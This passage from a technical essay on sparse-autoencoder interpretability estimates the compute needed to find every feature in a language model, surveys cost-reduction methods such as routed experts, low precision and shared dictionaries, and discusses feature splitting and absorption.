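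OpenAI's fitted formula for GPT-4 also has a floor, which falls as more latents are allowed to be active. With 60 active latents it is about 0.19, almost the same as for Gemma. That may be a coincidence, since the models, layers and training methods differ.

Both floors are extrapolations. The Gemma value of 0.186 comes from finite dictionaries and depends on assuming that the error follows a power law plus a constant at untested widths. A component that declined as slowly as the error on Gaussian noise would look almost flat over the tested widths but would eventually approach zero.

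In principle, the floor can't apply to every possible dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for practically every point in the activation space. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing. The fitted floor is better read as a forecast for a particular training method and number of active latents. If the forecast is right, making dictionaries wider will not recover everything they now leave out.

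The infinitely wide dictionary is an extreme case, but the tests on synthetic features showed a similar fault in small dictionaries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 more training runs on artificial data, none of which recovered a true feature, and concludes that a dictionary can fail in this way even when it reconstructs the data almost perfectly.

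### Why a small error can matter

The OpenAI team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the dictionary of 16 million latents, and measured how well the model then predicted text. The usual score for this test compares three prediction losses:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. The dictionary scored 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If, for illustration, the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 can be a serious drop in quality, because a language model's loss falls slowly as developers use more compute to train it.

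The team therefore asked how much pretraining compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had used. So what the dictionary left out at a single layer mattered a great deal to the model's predictions. But the 10% figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-4's knowledge or features that the dictionary captured, because it is based on average prediction, and a damaged large model may fail on different things from an intact smaller one.

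Variance explained can be misleading for a similar reason. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction could carry 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. Suppose that this direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and that the dictionary rebuilds it almost exactly. The FVU for everything else is then larger than the reported FVU by a factor of about

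$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

Their dictionaries for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Of the ten models, the Gemma 2 models had the least dominant direction, but it still carried 70–78% of the variance. The floor of 0.186 could therefore understate the error in the rest of Gemma's activations. Engels and colleagues may have reduced this understatement by leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text, since in some models the enormous values occur mainly at the first token.

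It is less clear whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful for their size. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee in which inserting reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. In follow-up studies by others, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues found that both the predictable part of the error and the remainder raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

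A small part of an activation can have most of the effect on a particular output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and others, who split the vector for a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions to which the model's output is especially sensitive, held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did this in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It also didn't test whether dictionaries lose the small part, but losing it would barely raise a dictionary's FVU.

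### Three percentages that measure different things

Researchers also report how much their tools explain using measures other than variance. The three figures below come from Anthropic's work.

| What the researchers counted | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations at one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% explained |
| Paths of influence from input to output, weighted by strength | An 18-layer model | 61% avoid the error |
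| Prompts for which the researchers found the explanation satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

These measurements are not on the same scale, even apart from the differences in models and tools. Variance gives more weight to large changes in the activations, whether or not they affect the output. Influence depends on effects, but also on the number of steps in a path. If 80% of the influence at each step passes through known latents, only about 51% gets through three steps without passing through the error. So the share of paths explained can fall as paths get longer, even if the dictionaries are equally good at every layer.

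The share of prompts with a satisfying explanation depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what satisfied them, and they describe it as their own judgement. An explanation may be satisfying even when much of the influence passes through the error, if that influence has little to do with the question being asked. One missing step can also spoil an explanation that accounts for nearly everything else.

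## What would it cost to find every feature?

Anthropic stated that finding a full set of features would take far more compute than training the model, but it published no calculation. Outsiders can still estimate the compute, because it depends mainly on the size of the model, the width of the dictionaries and the amount of text used to train them.

### The cost of one dictionary

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. When a network processes a token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the network takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight, which takes about 4 more. Pretraining a model with N weights on P tokens therefore takes about 6NP FLOP.

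The same rule applies to an autoencoder. Each of its n latents has an encoder template and a decoder direction, and both contain D numbers, where D is the length of the activation vector. That makes about 2nD weights, so training on T tokens costs about 12nDT. As a share of pretraining, this is

$$\frac{12\,nDT}{6\,NP} = \frac{2nD}{N} \times \frac{T}{P}$$

or the size of the dictionary relative to the model, multiplied by its amount of training text relative to the model's. Templeton and colleagues likewise write that the cost scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps, if the other settings stay the same.

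As an illustration, a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens. These numbers are realistic for a large open model, but they don't describe Claude or GPT-4, whose sizes are secret.

OpenAI trained its largest dictionary for GPT-4, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. A dictionary that wide for the illustrative model would have about 260 billion weights, nearly four times as many as the model itself. Training it on 40 billion tokens would still take only about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, because that is 0.27% as much text as the model was trained on. Training one such dictionary for each of the 80 layers would take about 80%.

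For a single layer, training a dictionary with a billion latents on a trillion tokens would take about 16 times as much compute as pretraining the model. Training one for each of the 80 layers would take about 1,250 times as much compute as pretraining.

### Why rare concepts cost so much more

The width and the amount of text probably have to grow together. In the Claude dictionaries, a concept with frequency f had an even chance of its own latent when there were about 1/f live latents. If the autoencoder also has to see each concept some number of times, m, before it can learn a latent for it, then T is m/f and the cost per layer is about

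$$12D \times \frac{1}{f} \times \frac{m}{f} = \frac{12Dm}{f^2}$$

Finding concepts ten times rarer would then take a hundred times more compute. The example with a billion latents corresponds to concepts that occur once in a billion tokens, with m equal to 1,000.

Experiments directly support only the rule for the width, and only for dictionaries with 1 to 12 million live latents. Nobody knows what m should be, or whether it is the same for common and rare concepts.

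Some evidence suggests that the amount of text needed to train a dictionary grows more slowly than its width. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI trained dictionaries of different widths until their error stopped improving appreciably. The number of tokens needed grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the width. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times wider would take about 45 times as much compute to train, rather than 100 times. If 16 million latents need 40 billion tokens, a billion latents would need about 590 billion at this rate, compared with 2.5 trillion if text grew in proportion to width. In the illustrative model, training on these two amounts of text would take about 9 and 39 times as much compute as pretraining.

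The OpenAI team say that the n^0.65 rule has to break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. Even before then, the rule may underestimate how much training rare concepts need. Convergence here means that the average error has leveled off, and rare concepts hardly affect that average, so the rarest latents could still be poorly trained. The team also didn't have enough compute to train the dictionary with 16 million latents to convergence, so the 1% in the example is the compute for an unfinished dictionary.

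Dead latents add to the computation required, since the frequency rule counts only live ones, but this extra computation looks avoidable. Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's largest dictionary were dead, and the auxiliary loss that helped keep that share low added about 10% to the computation.

### Skipping the zeros, and running the model

The 12 in the formula comes from six operations in each training step, each using about 2nD FLOP per token. Five of them mostly multiply by zero, because only a few latents are active on any token. OpenAI wrote sparse kernels, which are low-level routines that skip those multiplications. The encoder still has to compare every activation with every latent's template to determine which latents are active, so one full-size operation remains. In theory, the kernels can reduce training compute by a factor approaching six.

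For the illustrative model, this would lower the compute needed for the dictionary with 16 million latents from 1% of pretraining compute to 0.17%, and for the dictionary with a billion latents from 16 times pretraining compute to 2.6 times. The saving is large but happens only once. If the compute needed grows as the square of rarity, a sixfold saving would let the same compute cover concepts about 2.4 times rarer.

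The formula also leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations. Running the model on all T tokens takes about 2NT FLOP, or T/(3P) of pretraining compute. That is 0.09% for 40 billion tokens and 2% for a trillion, and a single run can supply activations for every layer. So for very wide dictionaries, this extra compute is minor.

Without sparse kernels, running the whole model takes more compute than training a dictionary on one layer if the dictionary has fewer than N/(6D) latents, or about 1.4 million in the example. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, for which the threshold is about 330,000. They found that generating activations was slower than training on them, which is consistent with the formula.

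### OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4

The estimates so far ask what it costs to reach concepts of a given rarity. The OpenAI team approached cost from another direction and measured how far the reconstruction error falls as the compute budget grows. For dictionaries at one layer of GPT-4, they fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where L is the fraction of variance unexplained and C is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is a floor that more compute doesn't lower (the previous section discussed what such a constant may contain). The remaining error falls very slowly. To halve it, the budget has to grow by a factor of

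$$2^{1/0.084} \approx 3{,}800$$

The formula gives an error of about 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and about 0.146 at the full amount. A hundred thousand times more compute would remove a little over a third of the error.

This last figure is a very long extrapolation. The published plot's compute axis has labels from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ of pretraining compute, so matching pretraining compute would be five orders of magnitude beyond the last label. Even within the tested range, the smallest dictionaries didn't fit the trend.

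Another of the team's formulas, for dictionaries trained to convergence, predicts that error would stay above about 0.16 at any width, even with 512 active latents per token, the largest number in the published fit. By that formula, no dictionary of this kind could reach 0.146. The exact value therefore deserves little trust, but both formulas predict that a good deal of error would remain even with enormous budgets.

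The team also call this way of choosing a dictionary "arguably unprincipled". Seeking the lowest loss for a given budget makes sense for a language model, which is trained for its predictions, but an autoencoder is trained for its latents. A wider dictionary has more ways to describe each activation, so it can reach a lower error without having better latents. Rare features also contribute almost nothing to the average error, so we can't use the curve to estimate what it would take to find them.

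The effect of model size on the cost is less clear. The OpenAI team compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design, keeping the number of active latents fixed. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened.

However, pretraining gets more expensive too. Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12D² weights. Substituting this into the ratio above, the cost of a dictionary for every layer comes to

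$$\frac{nT}{6DP}$$

of pretraining, whatever the number of layers. So the relative cost of a dictionary of fixed size *falls* as models become wider and train on more text. Whether it falls in practice depends on how fast n and T must grow, which the experiments on reconstruction error don't settle for rare concepts.

### What developers have spent

*Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the clearest account of an actual compute budget. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 dictionaries, with over 30 million latents in total, on every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on some layers of the 27B model. The paper reports that this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. It also puts the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute a larger model used to generate the labels Gemma 2 learned from.

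The formula above accounts for only part of this compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 20% of its compute is about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The dictionaries trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens each, and even at 16 billion for all 30 million latents, the formula gives only about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The rest probably went to running Gemma 2 and training dictionaries outside the main release. Projects also include experiments and failed runs, so the estimates in this section are more likely to be too low than too high for any given dictionary.

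Most of Gemma Scope's training budget went to training many dictionaries rather than very large ones, and they averaged about 75,000 latents each. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists training budgets of 4 billion tokens for the narrowest dictionaries, which had 16,384 latents, and 16 billion for those with a million. If the rule from the Claude study held at such small widths, which nobody has tested, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 16,000 tokens. It would miss most of the elements and cities in that study.

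He and colleagues compared the main projects of 2024:

| Model under study | Layers covered | Latents in the widest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One | 34 million |
| GPT-4 | One | 16 million |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | 1 million, for some layers only |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 131,072 |

Each team studied either one layer with a very wide dictionary or every layer with much narrower ones. A full set of features would need very wide dictionaries at every layer.

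In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a second suite, covering every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original suite, and trained over a trillion parameters. The billion-latent dictionary in the worked example would alone have 16 trillion.

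The new suite also includes tools that span several layers, which need more parameters per latent. A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one, so each latent needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. With the same number of latents at each of 80 layers, cross-layer transcoders would need 3,240 blocks of decoder directions, compared with 80 for ordinary transcoders.

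The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that adding layers raises both compute and memory. According to InfoQ (2026), Google's engineers had to design specialised sparse kernels to keep resource use proportional to the number of layers. The *Gemma Scope 2* model page lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B, probably because these transcoders require so much compute and memory.

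### Storage, descriptions and evaluation

In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's activation at one layer takes about 8,000 bytes, 4,096 times as much as the 2 bytes the token takes as text. In the illustrative model, a trillion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes of activations per layer, or 1.3 exabytes across all 80 layers. That total is about twelve times what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

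The activations must also be shuffled, or the autoencoder will learn spurious patterns from their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling became a bottleneck. By the time of a 2023 study on a one-layer model, the team had 100 terabytes of activations. They had split the shuffling into many jobs, but each job had to read the entire dataset, which eventually took days. They solved this by shuffling in several passes, each dividing the data into smaller files, until a single machine could hold one file.

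Storage is probably not a hard limit, because researchers can discard activations and regenerate them when needed. He et al. kept a buffer of recent activations in memory and refilled it as training used them up, which let them train dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. However, they had to run the model again for each new dictionary width at the same position. For the illustrative model, running it separately for every layer on a trillion tokens would take about 90% of the compute used in pretraining, since reaching the average layer requires running only half the model. Training the dictionaries would take far more, at 1,250 times the pretraining compute.

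Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary has to be trained only once to yield millions of latents. Finding the ones relevant to an application then usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe may need its own dataset for every concept. This is a fair argument for using dictionaries to look up a particular concept. But understanding all the latents requires describing each one, and a person who spent one minute on each of the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude dictionary would need about 100 working years.

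Language models can write the descriptions instead. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights reads 2,000 tokens of examples per latent. Describing a billion latents in one layer would then take about 4% as much compute as pretraining. The compute needed for descriptions grows in proportion to the number of latents, while the compute needed to train the dictionary grows roughly as the square of that number, so descriptions take up a smaller share of the total as dictionaries get wider.

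Describing rare latents also takes more text. Anthropic collected examples from a dataset of 100 million tokens. Finding 20 examples for a latent that fires once in a billion tokens would take about 20 billion tokens, and running a billion latents over that much text would take another 5% of pretraining compute per layer, even with sparse kernels.

Checking the descriptions is harder. The OpenAI team describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" can score well because it covers every case where the latent fires, but it also covers many where the latent doesn't. To catch this, the researchers must test descriptions on text where the latent doesn't fire. They call this "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 makes the predictions, and say overly broad descriptions become a more severe problem as latents get more specific.

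They therefore used a method that needs less compute, called Neuron to Graph, on GPT-2 small. It describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. To test these descriptions, they ran the model with every latent's activation predicted from its patterns. At best, the model did better than a simple one that predicts each token from the one before, but it lost most of what the autoencoder had captured, so this method's descriptions were not good enough to replace the latents.

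Evaluating the dictionaries takes little compute by comparison. Shi and colleagues report that a standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a dictionary with about 16,000 latents. Checking whether the tests are reliable takes much more, because researchers have to repeat them on many dictionaries. The audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used 500 to 650 hours on H100 chips for evaluation and about 84 hours to train the dictionaries. Pretraining a large model takes far more compute than any of this.

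### Would a full set cost more than pretraining?

For the illustrative model, the compute needed to find every feature depends mainly on how many features the existing dictionaries miss and whether each layer needs its own dictionary. The table starts with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens, then multiplies both by 10 and by 100. It gives compute as a multiple of pretraining compute, assuming the sparse kernels achieve the full sixfold saving.

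| Latents and tokens per layer | One layer | One layer, sparse kernels | 80 layers | 80 layers, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million, 40 billion | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 160 million, 400 billion | 1 | 0.17 | 80 | 13 |
| 1.6 billion, 4 trillion | 100 | 17 | 8,000 | 1,300 |

If dictionaries of the present size were nearly complete, a full set would cost less than pretraining. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude too small even for one layer, and Olah's rough count of places in San Francisco suggested they were too small by a factor of at least a hundred. At a hundred times the present size, a full set for one layer would cost much more than pretraining, and covering more layers would add to that. At ten times the present size, a full set for all 80 layers would still cost more than pretraining, but a full set for one layer might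 not.

The assumption about text matters less. If the amount of text grows as n^0.65, the 80-layer figures without sparse kernels become about 36 and 1,600, still far above 1. The choice of model also has a relatively small effect. For a model of the same size trained on a tenth as much text, the compute required relative to pretraining would be ten times higher, while each row of the table differs from the next by a factor of 100.

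The claim's most questionable assumption is that the methods stay the same. Activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so training 80 separate dictionaries from scratch may be wasteful, and the encoder may not have to check every latent on every token. The next section describes designs that exploit these possibilities. A full set may also need fewer latents than there are concepts, if combinations of broader latents can represent some concepts.

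Anthropic's claim seems likely to be true of the methods it was made about, but it is an extrapolation. Nobody has measured the total resources needed to find every feature. To measure them, researchers would need to know when they had found everything. They can't tell this from the reconstruction error, and widening the dictionary until no new concepts appear would use the same resources they were trying to estimate.

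The rarest concept a given budget can reach is easier to estimate than the cost of finding every feature. Suppose a concept needs 1,000 mentions to be found, no latents are dead, and the budget equals all the compute used for pretraining. If researchers used it all on one layer of the illustrative model, they could reach concepts that occur about once in 250 million tokens, or once in 620 million with sparse kernels. If they divided it among all 80 layers, they could reach concepts that occur about once in 28 million tokens, or once in 69 million with sparse kernels. The largest Claude dictionary, trained on a single layer, reached concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens.

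## How far can the cost be reduced?

The compute needed to train dictionaries for a whole model depends on the number of layers, the number of latents in each dictionary, the number of training tokens, and the computation per latent per token. Even with sparse kernels, the encoder has to compare every activation with every latent's template, so the largest further reduction comes from skipping most of those comparisons.

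### Routing activations to small dictionaries

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split one wide dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts. A router, which they train together with the experts, gives each expert a probability for the activation x:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\right)$$

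Only the most probable expert then encodes and rebuilds x. Its output is multiplied by its probability so that training can adjust the router. An extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts. A dictionary with n latents uses about 2nD/N weights per activation instead of 2nD, so the FLOP per activation fall by a factor of N.

Most of the tests used GPT-2 small. When each expert was as wide as an ordinary TopK dictionary, the two designs used about the same compute, but the Switch autoencoder had up to eight times as many latents and a lower reconstruction error. Across dictionaries of different sizes, it often matched TopK's error with about a tenth of the compute. When both had 24,576 latents in total, the Switch design was somewhat worse than TopK but still better than the older ReLU design, with up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per activation than ReLU.

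Switch dictionaries can duplicate latents across experts, because only one expert processes each token. For example, an expert that handles medical text and one that handles legal text may both need a latent for negation. In the Switch dictionaries, 5–10% of latents had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with practically none in TopK dictionaries. The design also worked less well outside the residual stream. On the MLP output of an early GPT-2 layer, the usual loss-based score was 89% with TopK but 70% with eight experts.

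Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *Beyond Redundancy*. At equal compute, the Switch autoencoder they tested had 32 times as many latents as a TopK autoencoder but no lower error, which they attribute to duplicate latents. Each of its experts had only 768 latents, compared with 24,576 in the equal-compute test by Mudide and colleagues, which may explain the disagreement. The design Xu and colleagues propose activates at least two experts per token, keeps the strongest latents across them, and amplifies the differences between the templates within each expert. They report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier designs with experts.

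Neither team tested whether rare concepts get a latent. They relied mainly on reconstruction error, which rare concepts hardly affect. Mudide and colleagues suspect the duplicated latents are mostly common ones.

### Lower precision

Training an autoencoder takes much more memory than storing it, because the usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. Storing the weights and averages with fewer bits saves memory and time. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven combinations of precision. For a dictionary with 262,144 latents on Gemma 2 2B, 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages reduced memory use by 55% and made each training step 1.4 times faster.

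Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halved memory use again, but made each step 1.3 to 1.4 times slower. With both methods, a single H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, could hold the model and train a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents.

That run lasted only 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens. It shows that a dictionary this wide fits on one chip, but not whether its latents are good, because chanind-goodfire measured quality only for dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents. At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours, and training on the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for its largest GPT-4 dictionary would take about three months.

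The 8-bit averages made no detectable difference on 113 classification tasks, but they raised the error on some unusually large activations 23-fold. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates aren't always lost, reduced the increase to about twofold. The result shows that a standard benchmark can miss serious damage on rare inputs. It doesn't directly concern rare concepts, because the large activations came from the first tokens of sequences, which the training data excluded.

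Some developers also train several dictionaries that differ only in how many latents may be active. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) replaces these with one dictionary that works at many levels of sparsity, and barely changes the time per training step. This avoids repeated runs, but the remaining run needs as many latents and tokens as before.

### Sharing dictionaries between layers

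Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) grouped layers by the average angle between their activations and trained one dictionary per group. Each dictionary was trained on a billion tokens, as many as a single-layer dictionary, with each activation drawn from a random layer in the group.

They tested this on three small open models from the Pythia family. The two larger models, with 24 and 16 layers, needed 9 and 6 dictionaries. This reduced total FLOP, including those used to run the model, by 53–54%, while the fraction of variance unexplained rose by about 0.015. Using the same compute to train a smaller dictionary for every layer gave worse results. In the largest model, inserting the reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 8.1% with the smaller dictionaries and 6.4% with the shared ones.

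For very wide dictionaries, running the model takes a small share of the compute, so using three dictionaries for every eight layers would reduce compute by a factor of about 2.7. One dictionary for all layers would save more, but it gave the worst reconstructions. The saving may also shrink for dictionaries wider than the largest in this study, which had 32,768 latents. If rarer features are more specific to particular layers, a shared dictionary would need extra latents to hold them all.

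Developers can also reuse an existing dictionary. Ghilardi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dictionary weights transferred between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma models, and between layers of the same model, though reconstructions got worse as the layers got further apart. Reuse can save most of the cost of training a second dictionary, but it doesn't reduce the cost of training the first. A dictionary trained on a base model also can't be expected to have latents for features that appeared only during fine-tuning, which may include the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

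### Learning rare features from less text

In the cost formula for rare concepts, 12Dm/f², m is the number of mentions an autoencoder needs to learn a latent. In plain gradient descent, a latent that is active a thousand times less often learns roughly a thousand times more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proposes BeFOND, a method that can compensate for this by rescaling each update using the Fisher information, a measure of how much information the data provide about a weight. On synthetic data, BeFOND detected rare features better than standard autoencoders did, and its features kept improving as the dictionary widened, while those of the standard autoencoders mostly levelled off.

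If a method like this reduced m from 1,000 to 100, training would take a tenth of the compute, or the same compute would reach concepts about three times rarer. The concept would still have to appear in the text, so the number of tokens needed would still grow in proportion to its rarity.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to help decide which latents are active. In its Gradient SAEs, the choice depends on how strongly the activation influences the model's output, as well as on the size of each latent's activation. Ordinary training tends to neglect features with small activations and large effects. At the same sparsity, reconstructions from Gradient SAEs preserved the model's behaviour better than those from ordinary SAEs. A fixed number of active latents can therefore do more, but the result doesn't show that training needs less text, and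 computing the gradients takes extra compute.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) use a similar score to select latents after training. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze its encoder templates, and retrain the rest of the dictionary. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. The 90% refers only to the small group of general latents that were candidates, so the result doesn't show that 197 latents account for most of the total score in the full dictionary of about 65,000. The aim was a consistent set of latents that researchers can reuse, and finding it took seven training runs.

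### Can the savings keep up with rarity?

The savings with a usable number can be combined, generously assuming that they multiply and that a faster operation counts as a cheaper one:

| Method | What it reduces | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse kernels | Multiplications by zero | 6× |
| Routing to experts | Latents checked per token | 10× |
| Low precision | Time per operation | 1.4× |
| Dictionaries shared between layers | Dictionaries per model | 2.7× |

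Together, these savings reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 225. For the illustrative model with 70 billion weights, training dictionaries with 1.6 billion latents at all 80 layers would otherwise take 8,000 times as much compute as pretraining. The savings reduce that to about 35 times, or about 7 times if the amount of text grew more slowly than the dictionary width, as in OpenAI's experiments. Because the compute needed grows as the square of a concept's rarity, a 225-fold saving lets the same amount of compute reach concepts only 15 times rarer.

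So constant savings lose to the square eventually, and in this example they have already lost. But the saving from routing doesn't have to be constant, because a wider dictionary can have more experts. Bringing the 35 down to 1 would take a 350-fold saving from routing instead of a tenfold one. The router itself would cost little. It adds ND weights to the 2nD/N that each activation uses, and the sum is smallest when

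$$N = \sqrt{2n}$$

or about 57,000 experts for 1.6 billion latents.

Duplication between experts limits the saving from routing. Mudide and colleagues compared designs with 8 and 64 experts when they measured the roughly tenfold saving at equal error. With more experts, each activation took less compute to process, but the dictionary needed more latents to reach the same error. This disadvantage shrank as dictionaries grew, which is encouraging, but their experiments stopped far short of a billion latents. Routing also doesn't reduce the number of weights to store. Each dictionary in the example would have about 26 trillion weights, more than 370 times as many as the model.

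### Is a full set necessary?

For many purposes, it may be enough to find a few relevant features. Someone who wants to detect requests for help with biological weapons, for example, doesn't need latents for San Francisco's coffee shops. There are ways to find just the relevant features with much less compute.

A probe is usually the method that takes the least compute to find a concept someone can already name. Running the illustrative model on a million tokens of labelled examples would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.000002% of pretraining. Even a million such probes would take only about 2%, although collecting a million labelled datasets would be a much bigger job. Martin-Linares and Ling note that where labels exist, probes often do as well as dictionary latents or better, and that the clearest advantage of dictionaries is finding concepts without labels. A probe cannot do this, and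 it also carries over any mistake in how people defined the concept, as a probe for black and white discs would have done in the Othello model.

Researchers can also look for directions without training an autoencoder, by calculating how small changes in an activation would alter the model's output. The experiment by Gurnee and others, in which a small part of a concept's vector had most of the effect, used directions of this kind. Researchers can, for example, choose an output, such as a particular word, and find the direction that most increases its probability. But this finds only directions that affect the chosen outputs, and a concept such as "biding one's time" may have no single word that indicates it.

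Another option is to find the directions that change the output most overall. This doesn't require a list, but if the method returns perpendicular directions, it can find at most as many as the activation has dimensions. That is too few for a layer in superposition, as Shi and colleagues note about principal component analysis and similar methods. A method based on small changes can also miss features that affect the output only in other contexts.

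Training a dictionary on text from one domain keeps some of the ability to discover unnamed concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a dictionary trained on broad text uses its limited number of latents on common patterns, and tests training on medical text instead. The resulting latents were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope. This is some evidence that a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's own training text matters, a question the Claude study left open.

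If so, training could take far less compute. Suppose that 1% of general text is medical, and that a concept appears only there, once in a billion tokens overall. In medical text it appears once in 10 million tokens. By the 1/N rule, the dictionary could be 100 times narrower, and it would need 100 times less text, so training would take 10,000 times less compute. Training a separate dictionary for each of 100 such domains would still take 100 times less compute than training one general dictionary, although each would have to learn the common features again.

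*Resurrecting the Salmon* goes further and concludes that domain dictionaries of reasonable size can learn every feature the domain requires. Its evidence is that the dictionaries leave little variance unexplained, but they could still miss features that are rare within medicine.

The saving also depends on the concept being more common in the domain than elsewhere. Drug interactions are more common in medical text, but deception may be about as rare there as anywhere else, so a medical dictionary would be no more likely to find it than a general dictionary of the same width. Researchers could collect text full of deception, but then they would have to name the concept before looking for it.

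## Is there a single correct set of features, and could we recognise it?

Searching for a full set of features, even for one domain, assumes that there is a fixed list to find. Existing dictionaries give some reason to doubt this, because their latents change with the dictionary's width, the number of latents that can be active at once, and the random initialisation. Either no fixed list exists or current methods recover it badly.

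### Splitting

A wider dictionary can have several latents in place of one, which researchers call splitting. For example, the number of San Francisco latents rose from one to two and then eleven as the dictionary widened. This may be because Claude has many features related to the city and a wider dictionary has room for more of them. But training can also split a feature that has no finer parts.

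Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which the artificial data formed two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra latents lowered the loss by encoding each point's position within its cloud, which was pure noise.

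Makelov and others also found splitting in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The two names can appear in only two orders, but the dictionary used at least ten latents to represent the order, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents do different things in the model.

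### Absorption and hedging

When a concept splits into several latents, they may still cover it together. Absorption is harder to notice because a latent that seems to represent a general concept does not activate on some of the cases it should cover.

Suppose a model has a parent feature, "starts with S", and a child feature, "the word *short*". The child never occurs without the parent. Let their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular and have length 1, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. The activation x is then $w_1$ on other S-words and $w_1 + w_2$ on "short". Now take a dictionary with two latents, where a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's job the child latent takes over:

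$$f_{\text{parent}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot x\big), \quad \text{direction } w_1$$

$$f_{\text{child}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x), \quad \text{direction } w_2 + \delta w_1$$

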